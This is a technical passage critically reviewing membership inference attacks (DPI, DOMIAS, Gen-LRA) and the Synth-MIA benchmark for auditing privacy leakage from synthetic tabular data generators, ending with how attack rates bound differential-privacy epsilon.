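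However, the same AUC could also occur with a serious leak. If 2% of members scored above every non-member and the other 98% were indistinguishable from non-members, the AUC would be 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. In this experiment, an attacker could then identify more than 300 members without mistaking any non-member for one. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that overall figures may not reveal precise attacks on a few individuals. Scoring each record separately can reveal more. When Yao and colleagues attacked a Bayesian network this way, the AUC was at least 0.6 for a fifth of its training records from the Adult dataset. The AUCs for TabDDPM do not show whether a leak is spread evenly across members or concentrated in a few. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate would help show this, but the 2024 paper does not report it.

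DPI can also produce a low AUC because it is insensitive. With k = 20, even a generator that published its training set unchanged would give DPI an AUC of only about 0.56. The Bayesian network's AUC of 0.532 is about half as far above 0.5 as that generator's would be, so it is less trivial than it looks.

The results also depend on the size of the training set. Chen and colleagues reached AUCs above 0.95 against two GANs trained on up to 512 face photographs, but the attacks weakened as the training sets grew. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that leakage from two other tabular diffusion models, ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, also fell with more training data, and that it rose with more training steps. The 0.510 result therefore applies to one attack on one configuration of TabDDPM, and is weak evidence that a model trained on a hospital's 500 patients would protect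 their privacy.

### Do better generators leak more?

Ward and colleagues compared DPI's AUC with three measures of quality. One was the accuracy of a classifier trained on synthetic data and tested on holdout records. The other two measured how far the synthetic data was from the training data, both overall and column by column. The Bayesian network, the random forest and TabDDPM did best on quality and had the highest AUCs. Ward and colleagues suggest that copying may be part of the reason, but say they have not established a cause.

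If quality and leakage were unrelated, the chance that the same three of eight generators would rank highest on both would be 1 in 56. This suggests a link, but the apparent trend is mainly a gap between those three and the other five, which have little or no detectable leakage. Two of the quality measures also improve as the synthetic data gets closer to the training set, so a generator could score better by copying. The classifier is a fairer measure because its test records come from outside T.

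A simpler reason to expect some relationship is that a generator gives an attacker nothing to use if its output doesn't resemble any real record. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why their simplest attack barely worked on two image models, both of which produced poor pictures.

However, quality and privacy do not always conflict. Van Breugel and colleagues compared generators on Californian housing data, measuring quality against holdout records. They found a trade-off overall, but some generators had both worse quality and more leakage than others. In AdsGAN, strengthening the penalty for resembling real records at first improved quality and reduced leakage, probably because it reduced overfitting. Strengthening it further made the data worse. The larger *Synth-MIA* benchmark also found that better generators tended to leak more.

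### Does TabDDPM copy a privileged group?

The strongest claim in the 2024 paper is that TabDDPM copies a small, privileged group, which threatens both privacy and fairness. Ward and colleagues took the training records with the highest 1% of DPI scores under TabDDPM, marked them on a two-dimensional map of the training data, and found them concentrated in an outlying region. Nearly all described married, white, middle-aged people in private industry with high capital gains and incomes above $50,000. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* later cites this result as evidence that the model heavily replicates records from certain demographic groups.

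But the analysis covers only training records. Even a perfect generator would give the top 1% of them ratios of 3 or more, with k = 20 and sets of equal size. These records could also form clusters by chance, because people in a small, isolated group share many of the same neighbours, so a few extra synthetic records there would give everyone in the group a high score. A generator that produced too many wealthy married people would have the same effect.

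Holdout records would distinguish copying from these explanations. One could pool the roughly 32,600 records in T and H and take the 326 with the highest scores. Without copying, about half of these should be members, and the number would rarely fall outside 145 to 181 by chance. Finding 240 members would be good evidence of copying. The overall AUC of 0.510 does not rule out such a result, because even if the top 1% of members outscored every non-member, they would add only 0.005 to the AUC.

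The auditor could also compute the AUC within the group, using members and non-members with the same characteristics. This would require a fairly large group. With 300 members and 300 non-members, the standard deviation of the AUC would be about 0.024, so a modest leak could go unnoticed. It would be better to define the group in advance, or to find it with one random split and test it with another.

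Van Breugel and colleagues made such a comparison with about 40,000 records of heart-failure patients. They trained TVAE on part of the data and measured how accurately attacks inferred membership among patients taking a particular type of blood-pressure drug, who were a distinct minority. Their own attack was significantly more accurate for this group than for patients overall. Calibrated GAN-Leaks also detected the extra risk, but the other attacks they compared did not. This is much better evidence that a generator exposes a minority, because an attack that gave everyone in the group a high score would have misclassified the non-members as members.

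For the Adult data, the missing comparison would also show who is harmed. If holdout members of the wealthy group score as highly as training members, the problem is over-representation. A lender that trained a model on the synthetic table would learn from too many wealthy married people, which could make its decisions worse for everyone else, but the scores would not reveal which wealthy people were in the training data. If only the training members score highly, the privacy risk falls on the wealthy group.

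## Density-ratio and likelihood-ratio attacks: DOMIAS and Gen-LRA

The Data Plagiarism Index estimates a density ratio by counting neighbours. DOMIAS, which van Breugel and colleagues published a year earlier, estimates the same ratio by modelling the synthetic and real data separately and dividing one density by the other. Gen-LRA, the Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack, adds a person's record to the reference set and checks whether this makes the nearby synthetic data look more likely. It comes from *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, which Ward revised for his 2026 dissertation.

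### DOMIAS: one density divided by another

The DOMIAS score of a record x is

p_S(x) / p(x),

where p_S is the density of the generator's output and p is the density of the population. A perfect generator has a ratio of 1 everywhere.

Attacks without a reference set can use only p_S. Van Breugel and colleagues object that a peak in the synthetic data may simply be a peak in the population, and that density depends on the scale used. For example, if p_S is 0.00002 per dollar at an income of $20,000 and 0.000004 per dollar at $200,000, the poorer person scores higher. Switching to a logarithmic scale multiplies each density by the income, giving 0.4 and 0.8, so the richer person scores higher. In a ratio of two densities, the same factor multiplies both and cancels. They prove that this holds for any invertible change of representation.

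The attack has four steps:

1. Fit a density model to the reference set R.
2. Fit another to the synthetic set S.
3. Divide the second density by the first at each test record.
4. Answer "member" above a threshold, such as the median score.

DOMIAS can use any density model. Van Breugel and colleagues mainly used a normalising flow and compared it with a kernel density estimator (KDE), which sums small Gaussians centred on each record.

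The main DOMIAS experiment attacked TVAE on California housing data with eight numerical columns. DOMIAS beat five versions of earlier attacks throughout, although every attack weakened as the training set grew. Most of its advantage came from the reference set. The flow did better than the KDE when data was plentiful, but the KDE did better on small samples, particularly for estimating p, the denominator, where a small error can change the score a lot.

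These conditions favoured the attacker. In the test that varied the length of training, for example, TVAE was trained on only 500 records, while the attacker had 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference records. Few insurers would have data on twenty times as many comparable patients as the hospital used for training. However, the attack could work with poor reference data. Knowing only the population mean and standard deviation of one column, median income, was better than having no reference information. In another test, the training data held only diabetics, and including a small share of other patients in the reference data hardly weakened the attack.

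On heart-failure patient records, 86.2% of the test records in the top fifth by DOMIAS score were members, compared with 74.9% for the next best attack. Half of the test records were members, so DOMIAS found 34% of members at a false positive rate of 5.5%.

### Wide tables and categorical columns

DOMIAS did much worse in the benchmark of 1,525 synthetic tables that Ward used to test Gen-LRA. It had the highest AUC of nine attacks in 10.0% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of many columns from that of mixed column types, but there are good reasons to expect both to weaken DOMIAS.

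Categorical variables have no density in the ordinary sense. One-hot encoding puts the records at isolated points, which a KDE handles poorly, so Ward numbered the categories instead. This imposes an arbitrary order on them. If "nurse" is 3, "pilot" is 4 and "teacher" is 9, a nurse counts as more similar to a pilot than to a teacher.

With many columns, a KDE also depends on very few records. For 500 records with 40 independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, Silverman's rule, a standard formula for the width of the Gaussians (the bandwidth), gives 0.82. At a typical point, the closest record then supplies more than half of the estimated density on average. The log of the DOMIAS score becomes roughly a comparison between two nearest-neighbour distances, much like calibrated GAN-Leaks.

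A better density model may avoid some of this. DOMIAS did well with a flow on the heart-failure table, which has 35 columns, 25 of them binary. It also outperformed competing attacks on face images that a neural network had first reduced to 128 numbers each. The weak benchmark result is therefore stronger evidence against DOMIAS with a KDE and a small reference set than against the density ratio itself.

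### Gen-LRA: adding a record to the reference set

Gen-LRA starts from the idea that if a generator has overfitted to a patient, her record should help to explain the synthetic records around her. For a test record x*, the attack works as follows:

1. Fit a KDE to the m records in R. Call its density p̂_R.
2. Add x* to R and fit the KDE again.
3. Find the k synthetic records nearest to x*. The default is k = 10.
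4. For each of them, subtract the log of its density under the first fit from the log of its density under the second.
5. Add up the k differences.

In symbols, the score is

Î(x*) = Σ [ln p̂_{R∪{x*}}(s) − ln p̂_R(s)],

where the sum runs over the k synthetic neighbours s.

Let K_h(s − x*) be the height, at s, of a Gaussian of width h centred on x*. Adding x* to the KDE gives this Gaussian a weight of 1/(m + 1) and shrinks everything else slightly, so the new density at s is

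[m·p̂_R(s) + K_h(s − x*)] / (m + 1).

If x* changes the density only a little, the approximation ln(1 + u) ≈ u gives the closed form

Î(x*) ≈ (1/(m + 1)) · Σ [K_h(s − x*)/p̂_R(s) − 1].

A synthetic record therefore adds most to the score when it is close to x* and has little real data around it. If the record is far from x*, the first term is nearly zero, so the record lowers the score by about 1/(m + 1).

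If the bandwidth stays fixed, the formula for the new density also lets the attacker evaluate one extra Gaussian instead of doing a second fit.

### A one-column example

Suppose age is the only column, R and S each hold 1,000 patients, and the bandwidth is two years. Patient A is 90 and patient B is 60. Each year of age contains 0.05% of the population near 90 and 4% near 60. With a perfect generator, A's three nearest synthetic patients would be about 1, 2 and 3 years away in age, and B's three nearest would all be within two weeks.

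For A's nearest neighbour, K_h(1) = 0.176 and p̂_R = 0.0005, so the ratio is 352. Its exact contribution is ln(1 + 351/1,001) = 0.30, while the closed form gives 0.35. The other two neighbours add 0.22 and 0.12. The table shows the exact scores for k = 3, before and after the generator adds one exact copy of the patient.

| | Gen-LRA score | DOMIAS ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, perfect generator | 0.64 | 1.0 |
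| A, one copy added | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| B, perfect generator | 0.012 | 1.0 |
| B, one copy added | 0.012 | 1.0 |

Neither attack detects the copy of B, whose age is already close to that of many synthetic patients. The copy of A raises both scores. But Gen-LRA also gives A a much higher score than B when the generator is perfect, because any synthetic record in a sparse region raises its score. Ward suggests zero as a natural threshold, arguing that a positive score implies some local overfitting. In this example both patients score above zero without any overfitting, so an auditor should set the threshold from known non-members.

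The effect of B's crowded surroundings matters less in a wide table, where almost everyone is far from everyone else.

### A definition of how much and how closely a generator copies

To work out when the attack should succeed, Ward models local overfitting with two numbers, a strength ε and a scale ρ. The generator's density is

p_S(s) = p(s) + (ε/|T|) · Σ φ_ρ(s; x_i) + r(s),

where the sum runs over the training records x_i. Each φ_ρ is a bump of extra probability within a distance of about ρ from one training record, with a total mass of 1. The residual r removes a mass of ε elsewhere, so that the density still integrates to 1.

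As a definition of copying, this needs one more condition. Because r can have any shape, it could cancel the bumps exactly, and a perfect generator would then fit the formula with any ε. The simulation avoids this by removing the mass in proportion to the population density, so that r = −ε·p and

p_S(s) = (1 − ε)·p(s) + (ε/|T|) · Σ φ_ρ(s; x_i).

The generator draws a share ε of its output from around individual training records and the rest from the population. The typical size of the changes it makes to its copies is ρ. A perfect generator has ε = 0, while one that resamples its training set has ε = 1 and ρ = 0.

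This ε is a share of the output, not the ε of differential privacy. A generator whose output is 1% exact copies of training records has an overfitting strength of only 0.01, but if the records are continuous, it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

The model also gives every training record the same ε and ρ. Ward accepts that this is unrealistic, since generators tend to memorise rare records more strongly.

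### The score-gap theorem

Let μ₁ be the expected Gen-LRA score of a member and μ₀ that of a non-member. The theorem states that, to leading order,

μ₁ − μ₀ ≳ [k·ε / ((m + 1)·|T|)] · Ψ,

where ≳ means "at least about". The proof defines Ψ as the overlap between the attacker's Gaussian around x* and the generator's bump around it, with more weight where real data is scarce:

Ψ = ∫ K_h(s − x*)·φ_ρ(s; x*)/p̂_R(s) ds.

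The gap should therefore grow in proportion to ε, and shrink if the bandwidth is much wider than ρ and blurs the bump away.

The theorem assumes that the closed form is accurate and that p̂_R stays above a positive constant at the synthetic neighbours. Its proof, which is only a sketch, also assumes that the residual does not depend on whether x* is a member, and that choosing the nearest synthetic records affects members and non-members equally.

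That last assumption, that the k neighbours are k random outputs, is doubtful. If S and T both hold 500 records and ε is 0.5, ten random outputs contain 0.01 copies of a given member on average. But S as a whole contains 0.5 copies on average, and close copies will nearly always be among the ten nearest records. The formula can therefore understate the gap by a factor of up to 50.

The proof also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. A non-member's Gaussian overlaps with the bumps of all |T| training records, while a member's overlaps with its own bump and |T| − 1 others. The difference is the member's overlap with its own bump minus a typical overlap with another record's bump, which goes to zero as the bumps widen. Finally, a gap between two averages doesn't guarantee a high AUC or a useful true positive rate. The theorem helps explain where the signal comes from, but the simulation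 is a better guide to its size.

### The simulation

Ward drew T, H and R, with 500 records each, from a population with 40 independent, normally distributed columns. The simulated generator also produced 500 records. For each one, with probability ε, it took a random training record and added noise with standard deviation ρ to every column. Otherwise it drew a fresh record from the population. He repeated each setting ten times and compared Gen-LRA, with k = 1 and k = 10, against DOMIAS and the uncalibrated GAN-Leaks attack.

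With ε at 0.5, the results depended on how closely the generator copied:

- **ρ below about 0.7.** DOMIAS, GAN-Leaks and Gen-LRA with k = 1 all reached an AUC of about 0.69 and found about 40% of members without a false positive. Gen-LRA with k = 10 found fewer, because nine of its ten neighbours were mostly noise.
- **ρ between about 0.7 and 1.5.** DOMIAS and GAN-Leaks lost most of their power, and Gen-LRA with k = 10 was clearly the best.
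- **ρ above about 1.5.** No attack did much better than guessing.

No attack could have done much better in the first range. About 250 random copies of 500 members leave 61% of the members uncopied, and nothing distinguishes those people from non-members. An attack that identified the 39% who were copied and guessed on everyone else would have an AUC of 0.70.

When ρ = 1 and every output is a copy, about 63% of members are copied at least once, so by the same reasoning the highest possible AUC is 0.82. Gen-LRA came close to that limit, reaching about 0.81 with k = 10. It found about 40% of members with no false positives, roughly twice as many as GAN-Leaks and four times as many as DOMIAS.

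Some of this advantage probably comes from the way the simulation makes copies. At ρ = 1, a copy is typically 6.3 (the square root of 40) from its source. When half of the output is fresh, a member's nearest unrelated synthetic record is also between 6 and 7 away, so the distance from the member to the synthetic data reveals little. But adding noise to all 40 columns makes the copy an outlier, typically about 8 from the nearest reference record. Gen-LRA measures closeness from the synthetic record, so it can detect that the member is unusually close. A real generator that kept its near-copies within the normal range of the data would give Gen-LRA less of an advantage.

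In the simulation, all four attacks improved roughly linearly as ε rose, which supports the predicted dependence on ε. The evidence on bandwidth is mixed. A bandwidth ten times Silverman's value made the attack fail, as predicted, but one ten times smaller than Silverman's value made almost no difference. This is probably because the nearest reference record already dominates the KDE in 40 dimensions, so a narrower Gaussian enlarges the scores without changing their order much.

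The closed form fails in these conditions. Near an exact copy, the Gaussian around x* is trillions of times larger than the Gaussians around all 500 reference records combined. The logarithm turns that factor into a contribution of about 30, but the linear approximation leaves it in the trillions.

### The benchmark of 1,525 synthetic tables

The main benchmark used 35 public data sets, nine generators and up to five random seeds, which produced 1,525 synthetic tables. The generators included TabDDPM, TVAE, CTGAN, the language-model generator RealTabFormer, and TabSyn, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the data. Ward trained each generator on 80% of the data, split the remainder equally between H and R, and tested at most 1,000 members and as many non-members. Gen-LRA always used k = 10.

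The table compares six of the nine attacks. "Classifier" is a model trained to distinguish synthetic records from reference records. The first two numeric columns cover all 1,525 runs. The other three are averages over only the 100 runs with the most leakage on the measure in question.

| Attack | Best AUC, all runs | Best at zero false positives, all runs | Mean AUC, top 100 | Members found at zero false positives, top 100 | Members found at 1% false positives, top 100 |
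|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 38.6% | 42.1% | 0.589 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| GAN-Leaks | 9.0% | 17.4% | 0.579 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Calibrated GAN-Leaks | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.570 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Classifier | 16.0% | 9.6% | 0.557 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| DOMIAS | 10.0% | 12.7% | 0.546 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| DPI | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.526 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The results across all runs are good evidence that Gen-LRA is the best single choice of the nine attacks for an attacker who knows nothing about the generator. Its average rank by AUC was 2.83, against 4.42 for DOMIAS and 4.50 for DPI. At least one other attack still beat it in about 60% of runs. DPI's poor result at zero false positives is probably due to the ties that arise when S is eight times as large as R.

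Ranks do not show how much leakage any attack found, and the top-100 averages exaggerate it. Eight of the data sets have fewer than 1,000 records, and therefore fewer than 100 non-members to test on. AUCs from such small tests vary widely by chance. Given the sizes of the data sets, the highest 100 AUCs from 1,525 runs would average roughly 0.57 even if no generator leaked anything. In the smallest data set, with about 52 non-members, an attack that scored records at random would on average find 2% of members with no false positives. With fewer than 100 non-members, a 1% false-positive limit also allows no false positives, so Gen-LRA's almost identical figures at 0% and 1% suggest that many of its top runs used these small data sets.

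Leakage depends on the generator as well as on chance. RealTabFormer produced 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUC, compared with the 11 expected if every generator had an equal share. It often outputs near-exact copies of training records, which explains why simple distance attacks came close to Gen-LRA in these 100 runs.

Gen-LRA is the only attack for which the benchmark reports mean AUCs across all runs, and it reports them by generator. The lowest was about 0.518, for PATEGAN with a differential-privacy ε of 1, which also produced the least useful data. RealTabFormer, TabSyn and the adversarial random forest had the highest AUCs and the best data quality.

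Ward argues that these results understate how well Gen-LRA performs, because an auditor who knows which records are members could try every k with almost no extra computation and report the strongest result. But the highest of many noisy AUCs is too high on average, so the auditor would need to test the chosen k on fresh members and non-members.

### Does DOMIAS test the wrong hypothesis?

Ward argues that DOMIAS "tests the wrong hypothesis". DOMIAS tests whether x* lies where synthetic data is denser than real data, while Gen-LRA measures the effect of including x*. But the attacker adds x* to the reference set, not to the generator's training set, so Gen-LRA is a less direct test of membership than it sounds. Neither attack shows what the generator would have produced without x*, though an attack that uses imitation generators comes closer.

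The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives Gen-LRA less support than Ward suggests. Under the lemma, a likelihood ratio is the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. Here, that ratio would compare the probabilities that the actual generator produces S after training with x* and without it. Gen-LRA replaces both probabilities with a KDE fitted to other people's records, so the lemma does not guarantee that its test is the most powerful.

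The closed form also shows how similar the two attacks are. If Gen-LRA summed over all synthetic records instead of the nearest k, its expected score would be approximately

(|S|/(m + 1)) · [∫ K_h(s − x*)·p_S(s)/p̂_R(s) ds − 1].

The integral is the density ratio averaged over a small area around x*. To a first approximation, the full sum is a smoothed DOMIAS score and would rank people in nearly the same order as DOMIAS does. It would also share the main weakness of DOMIAS, which is that over-representation raises the scores of members and non-members alike.

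Another supposed advantage of Gen-LRA is that it does not depend on how the data is encoded. Van Breugel and colleagues proved the same property for DOMIAS, but in both cases it holds only for the true densities, not for KDE estimates. In a smaller experiment by Ward, Gen-LRA's mean AUC over its top 100 runs was 0.616 with categories encoded as numbers and 0.575 after a standard method of compressing the columns.

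The best argument for the density ratio is that it isolates the right signal and lets the attacker choose how to estimate it. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) explains that dividing by the reference density shows where synthetic data is concentrated because of the training records rather than because of the population. *TAMIS* (2025) describes MAMA-MIA, an attack inspired by DOMIAS for adversaries who know the generator and its settings. It replaces general density models with the statistics that the generator probably took from its training data. The benchmark tested a much weaker density-ratio attack, which used a KDE and a reference set one-eighth the size of the training set.

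Gen-LRA does perform better, but this seems to come from a better way of estimating local overfitting in small, wide samples rather than from a different hypothesis. The method combines evidence from several synthetic records and compares each of them with the real data around it. More powerful density models do not necessarily help. When Ward replaced the KDE with a flow, Gen-LRA's highest AUCs fell from above 0.65 to about 0.56, partly because the random differences between two separately trained flows are larger than the effect of adding one record. For wider tables, he suggests estimating the density ratio directly, though existing methods would need changes to detect the effect of a single record.

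## The Synth-MIA benchmark: many attacks on 48 data sets

Gen-LRA was the best single attack in Ward's 2026 benchmark, but another attack beat it on about 60% of the synthetic tables. An auditor who runs only one attack may therefore miss a leak that another would find. In *Synth-MIA* (September 2025), Ward and colleagues propose running many attacks on every table and reporting the strongest result. They applied this to 48 data sets from OpenML, a public repository.

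### How the benchmark works

Ward and colleagues split each data set once into T, H and R in the ratio 80:10:10. They trained nine generators on T, each with five random seeds, and produced a synthetic set S as large as T. They then ran ten attacks on up to 1,000 members and up to 1,000 non-members, and kept the highest AUC and the highest true positive rates for each table. (The paper's list of data sets has 49 rows, but two share an identifier and a size, so 48 is probably right. A later passage says 57.)

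Five of the ten attacks are DPI, Gen-LRA, DOMIAS and the two versions of GAN-Leaks. Two others train a model to distinguish synthetic from reference records and use its output as the score. One uses a random forest, and the other, LOGAN, uses a neural network. Another two count the synthetic records within a fixed distance of the target, and the last estimates the density of the synthetic data alone. None of the attacks requires knowledge of the generator. A full audit took about three minutes per table on average, most of it spent on Gen-LRA.

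The argument for reporting the maximum is that a publisher can't know which attack an adversary will choose. Ward and colleagues add that the maximum is an exact bound on the leakage if the adversary can use only the attacks in the audit. This holds only if the auditor knows each attack's success rate exactly. In practice, the auditor can only estimate these rates from a limited number of test records, and the highest of ten noisy estimates is too high on average. An insurer also couldn't tell which attack works best, because it has no membership labels to compare attacks with, as Ward points out in his dissertation. The maximum can also be too low, since the adversary might know the generator or have a better attack.

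### The strongest attack on each generator

The table gives the average result of the strongest attack and the average DCR share, which is the proportion of synthetic records whose nearest real record is in T. The paper gives no random baseline, so the last row is an addition. It shows the values expected from ten independent random scores and a perfect generator, given the sizes of the data sets.

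| Generator | Best AUC | Members found with no false positives | Members found at 10% false positives | DCR share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN (ε = 1) | 0.536 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 0.742 |
| Normalising flow | 0.538 | 2.6% | 14.6% | 0.754 |
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 2.8% | 15.4% | 0.752 |
| AdsGAN | 0.546 | 2.9% | 15.4% | 0.751 |
| TabDDPM | 0.548 | 2.7% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 3.0% | 16.6% | 0.758 |
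| Adversarial random forest | 0.564 | 3.3% | 17.5% | 0.765 |
| TabSyn | 0.569 | 4.3% | 18.6% | 0.758 |
| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 5.3% | 22.4% | 0.774 |
| *Expected without leakage* | *0.536* | *1.9%* | *14%* | *0.74* |

Ward and colleagues conclude from the third column that every generator makes 2–5% of its training set "perfectly detectable", but much of that percentage is due to chance. Suppose an attack gives every record a random score. A given member and the n non-members are equally likely to have the highest score among them, so the member outscores all the non-members with probability 1/(n + 1). On average, such an attack therefore detects 1/(n + 1) of the members with no false positives.

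Keeping the best of ten makes this worse. The share found by a random score has roughly an exponential distribution, and the largest of ten independent draws from such a distribution averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 times the mean. The expected result is therefore about 2.9/(n + 1):

| Records in the data set | Non-members, n | One random score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
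| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Thirteen of the benchmark's 48 data sets have fewer than 1,000 records and so fewer than 100 non-members, and the smallest has 50. Averaged over all the data sets, the best of ten random scores would find about 1.9% of members. Its average AUC, estimated from the AUC's standard deviation for each data set, would be 0.536, the same as PATE-GAN's result.

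This baseline is approximate. The ten attacks partly measure the same thing, and if they behaved like five independent scores, the baseline would fall to 0.527 for the AUC and 1.5% for the members found. But Ward and colleagues ran DPI and Gen-LRA with six values of k each, and counting every value as a separate attempt would give twenty scores and raise the baseline to about 0.544 and 2.3%. The averages for PATE-GAN, the normalising flow and CTGAN are within this range or close to it, while those for RealTabFormer, TabSyn and the adversarial random forest are clearly above it.

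Even generators whose average is near the baseline probably leaked a lot from some tables. Across tables, the share of training records found with no false positives has a standard deviation of 4.6 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the generator, while chance would produce about 2.

An auditor can measure the chance level for a given table without training anything. She shuffles the "member" and "non-member" labels among the test records, finds the best of the ten results again, and repeats this a thousand times. The attack scores stay the same, so the procedure is fast and accounts for any correlation between attacks. If the true labels give a higher maximum than nearly all the shuffles, the leak is real.

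Shuffling tests whether there is a leak but does not correct the estimate of its size. To correct the estimate, the auditor can choose the attack using part of the test data and report its result on the rest. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier toolbox for such audits, uses 10% of the test samples to choose an attack and a threshold, and the other 90% to estimate a privacy bound. However, an auditor with only 50 non-members has little data to split.

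### Data quality and data size

Every generator was tested on the same data sets and so has the same baseline, which makes the differences between generators more trustworthy than the figures themselves. RealTabFormer and TabSyn had the highest AUCs and usually produced the best data, judged by how well a classifier trained on the synthetic table predicted real records and by two measures of distance between the real and synthetic distributions. This is reasonable evidence of a trade-off between quality and privacy among current generators, but nine generators are too few to show that better data has to leak more.

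The evidence on training size is weaker. Ward and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between the size of the training set and the best AUC, and they advise publishers to train on as much data as they can. But smaller data sets have fewer test records, which raises the best AUC by chance, from 0.52 with 1,000 non-members to 0.57 with 50. This effect alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. The advice is still sensible, because experiments that varied the training size directly also found less leakage from larger sets.

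Publishing more synthetic records made little difference to the attacks' success. Ward and colleagues generated tables one, two and three times as large as the training set. The best AUC differed significantly between sizes, but size accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their analysis.

### Why DPI ranked both first and last

Ward and colleagues also ranked the ten attacks on every table. These are the mean ranks of five of them, where 1 is best:

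| Attack | AUC | No false positives | 1% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | 3.60 | 6.52 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Gen-LRA | 4.00 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 3.73 |
| Calibrated GAN-Leaks | 4.57 | 4.20 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Random forest | 4.92 | 6.19 | 5.42 | 5.35 |
| Count within a fixed distance | 6.47 | 6.20 | 6.05 | 6.11 |

Of the ten attacks, DPI had the best mean rank by AUC but the worst when no false positives were allowed, probably because it has few distinct scores. The number of synthetic records among k neighbours is a whole number from 0 to k, so with k = 10, up to 2,000 people share only 11 possible scores. To find a member with no false positives, DPI has to score that member strictly higher than every non-member.

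This is often impossible, because S is eight times as large as R and many people therefore tie for the maximum score. Even with a perfect generator, 31% of non-members get the maximum score for k = 10, though only 5.3% do for k = 25 and 0.3% for k = 50. No member can score higher than these non-members. Ties lower the AUC less because it counts each one as half a win.

The other ranks fit this explanation. The random forest and one of the two attacks that count records within a fixed distance also produce many ties, and they had the next-worst ranks at zero false positives. A continuous tie-breaker, such as the distance to the nearest synthetic record, might improve DPI considerably.

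DPI may rank first by AUC partly because it was tested with six values of k. If Ward and colleagues used the best value for each table, DPI and Gen-LRA had six chances while most other attacks had one. Even if all ten attacks were random, six independent chances would give these two a mean rank of about 2.6, compared with 6.2 for the others. In Ward's later benchmark, which fixed k at 10 for Gen-LRA, Gen-LRA still came first by mean AUC rank, but DPI was fifth of nine.

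Where little information leaks, chance also decides which attack wins, so the lack of a consistent winner is weak evidence that auditors need every attack. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on only 25.4% of tables, and every attack won on some. But the standard deviations of the attacks' AUC ranks run from 2.2 to 3.2, and a completely random order would give 2.9. Running several attacks is still worthwhile, since generators leak in different ways.

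### DCR shares near 0.75

Ward and colleagues compare the DCR share with a target of 0.5, which is wrong for sets of unequal size and makes shares of 0.742 to 0.774 look like serious copying by every generator. If they compared the whole training set with a holdout or reference set one-eighth its size, a perfect generator would score 8/9, or 0.89.

The reported shares are lower than that, probably because the limit of 1,000 records per set applied here too. The chance level would then be 0.89 for the smallest data sets but 0.5 for those with at least 10,000 records, where both sets have 1,000. It would average 0.74 over all the data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This fits the reported averages and their standard deviations, which are 0.15 to 0.19. If so, PATE-GAN's share is almost exactly what a perfect generator would score, and RealTabFormer's is 0.035 higher.

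The same problem affects the correlation of 0.225 between the DCR share and the best AUC, which Ward and colleagues cite as proof that the DCR share is inadequate. Both measures are high by chance in small data sets. That alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.3, so the reported correlation is almost no evidence of whether the two measures detect the same leaks.

Averaging by generator removes the differences between data sets, and the nine pairs of averages in the table have a correlation of 0.91. The generators with the most leakage have the worst DCR shares, although Ward and colleagues write that they have the best. RealTabFormer has the highest share, which is the worst. On this evidence, the DCR share is a fair guide to which generators copy more. It may still miss individual people at risk, as the "Holland-Netherlands" experiment showed for related distance tests. Scassola,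 Coser and Saccani (2026), who work for Aindo, also write that DCR has limited sensitivity to membership attacks.

### From attack rates to a bound on epsilon

Attacks can also test a promise of differential privacy. Many generators promise a slightly weaker version with a second parameter, δ, a very small probability that the limit set by ε fails. Let D be a training set that contains the target's record and D′ the same set without it. If A is the set of synthetic tables for which the attacker answers "member", then Pr[G(D) ∈ A] is the true positive rate (TPR) and Pr[G(D′) ∈ A] is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy therefore says that

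TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

It also applies to the tables for which the attacker answers "non-member", with D and D′ exchanged. The true negative rate (TNR) and false negative rate (FNR) must then satisfy TNR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains, an auditor can invert such a limit to get a lower bound on ε from the attack's results. When δ is zero, the two limits together give

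ε ≥ ln max{TPR/FPR, TNR/FNR}.

Suppose a publisher claims ε = 1. An auditor trains 1,000 generators with the target's record and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the target as a member for 600 generators in the first group and 200 in the second, so TPR/FPR = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and TNR/FNR = 0.8/0.4 = 2. The larger ratio gives an estimated lower bound on ε of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is above 1 and so seems to refute the claim.

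But the rates are estimates, and their 95% confidence intervals include a true positive rate as low as 56.9% and a false positive rate as high as 22.6%. Those values give a bound of ln(0.569/0.226) ≈ 0.92, which is too low for the auditor to reject the claim. With 10,000 generators in each group and the same rates, the bound would be about 1.04, and the auditor could reject the claim.

Confidence intervals matter most when there are no false positives. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that without them, a single true positive and no false positives would imply an infinite ε, even though two more trials might remove that evidence entirely.

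The 2024 paper on DPI by Ward and colleagues gives a faulty version of this bound that is always zero. It cites *TAPAS*, by Houssiau and colleagues, for the formula, but the formula in *TAPAS* is correct. *Synth-MIA* makes a different mistake by using the term "effective epsilon level" for the highest true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is not a value of ε.

The bound also requires a particular experiment:

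1. The auditor fixes two training sets that differ only in the target's record.
2. She trains the generator many times on each, independently.
3. The attack examines each synthetic table and guesses which training set produced it.
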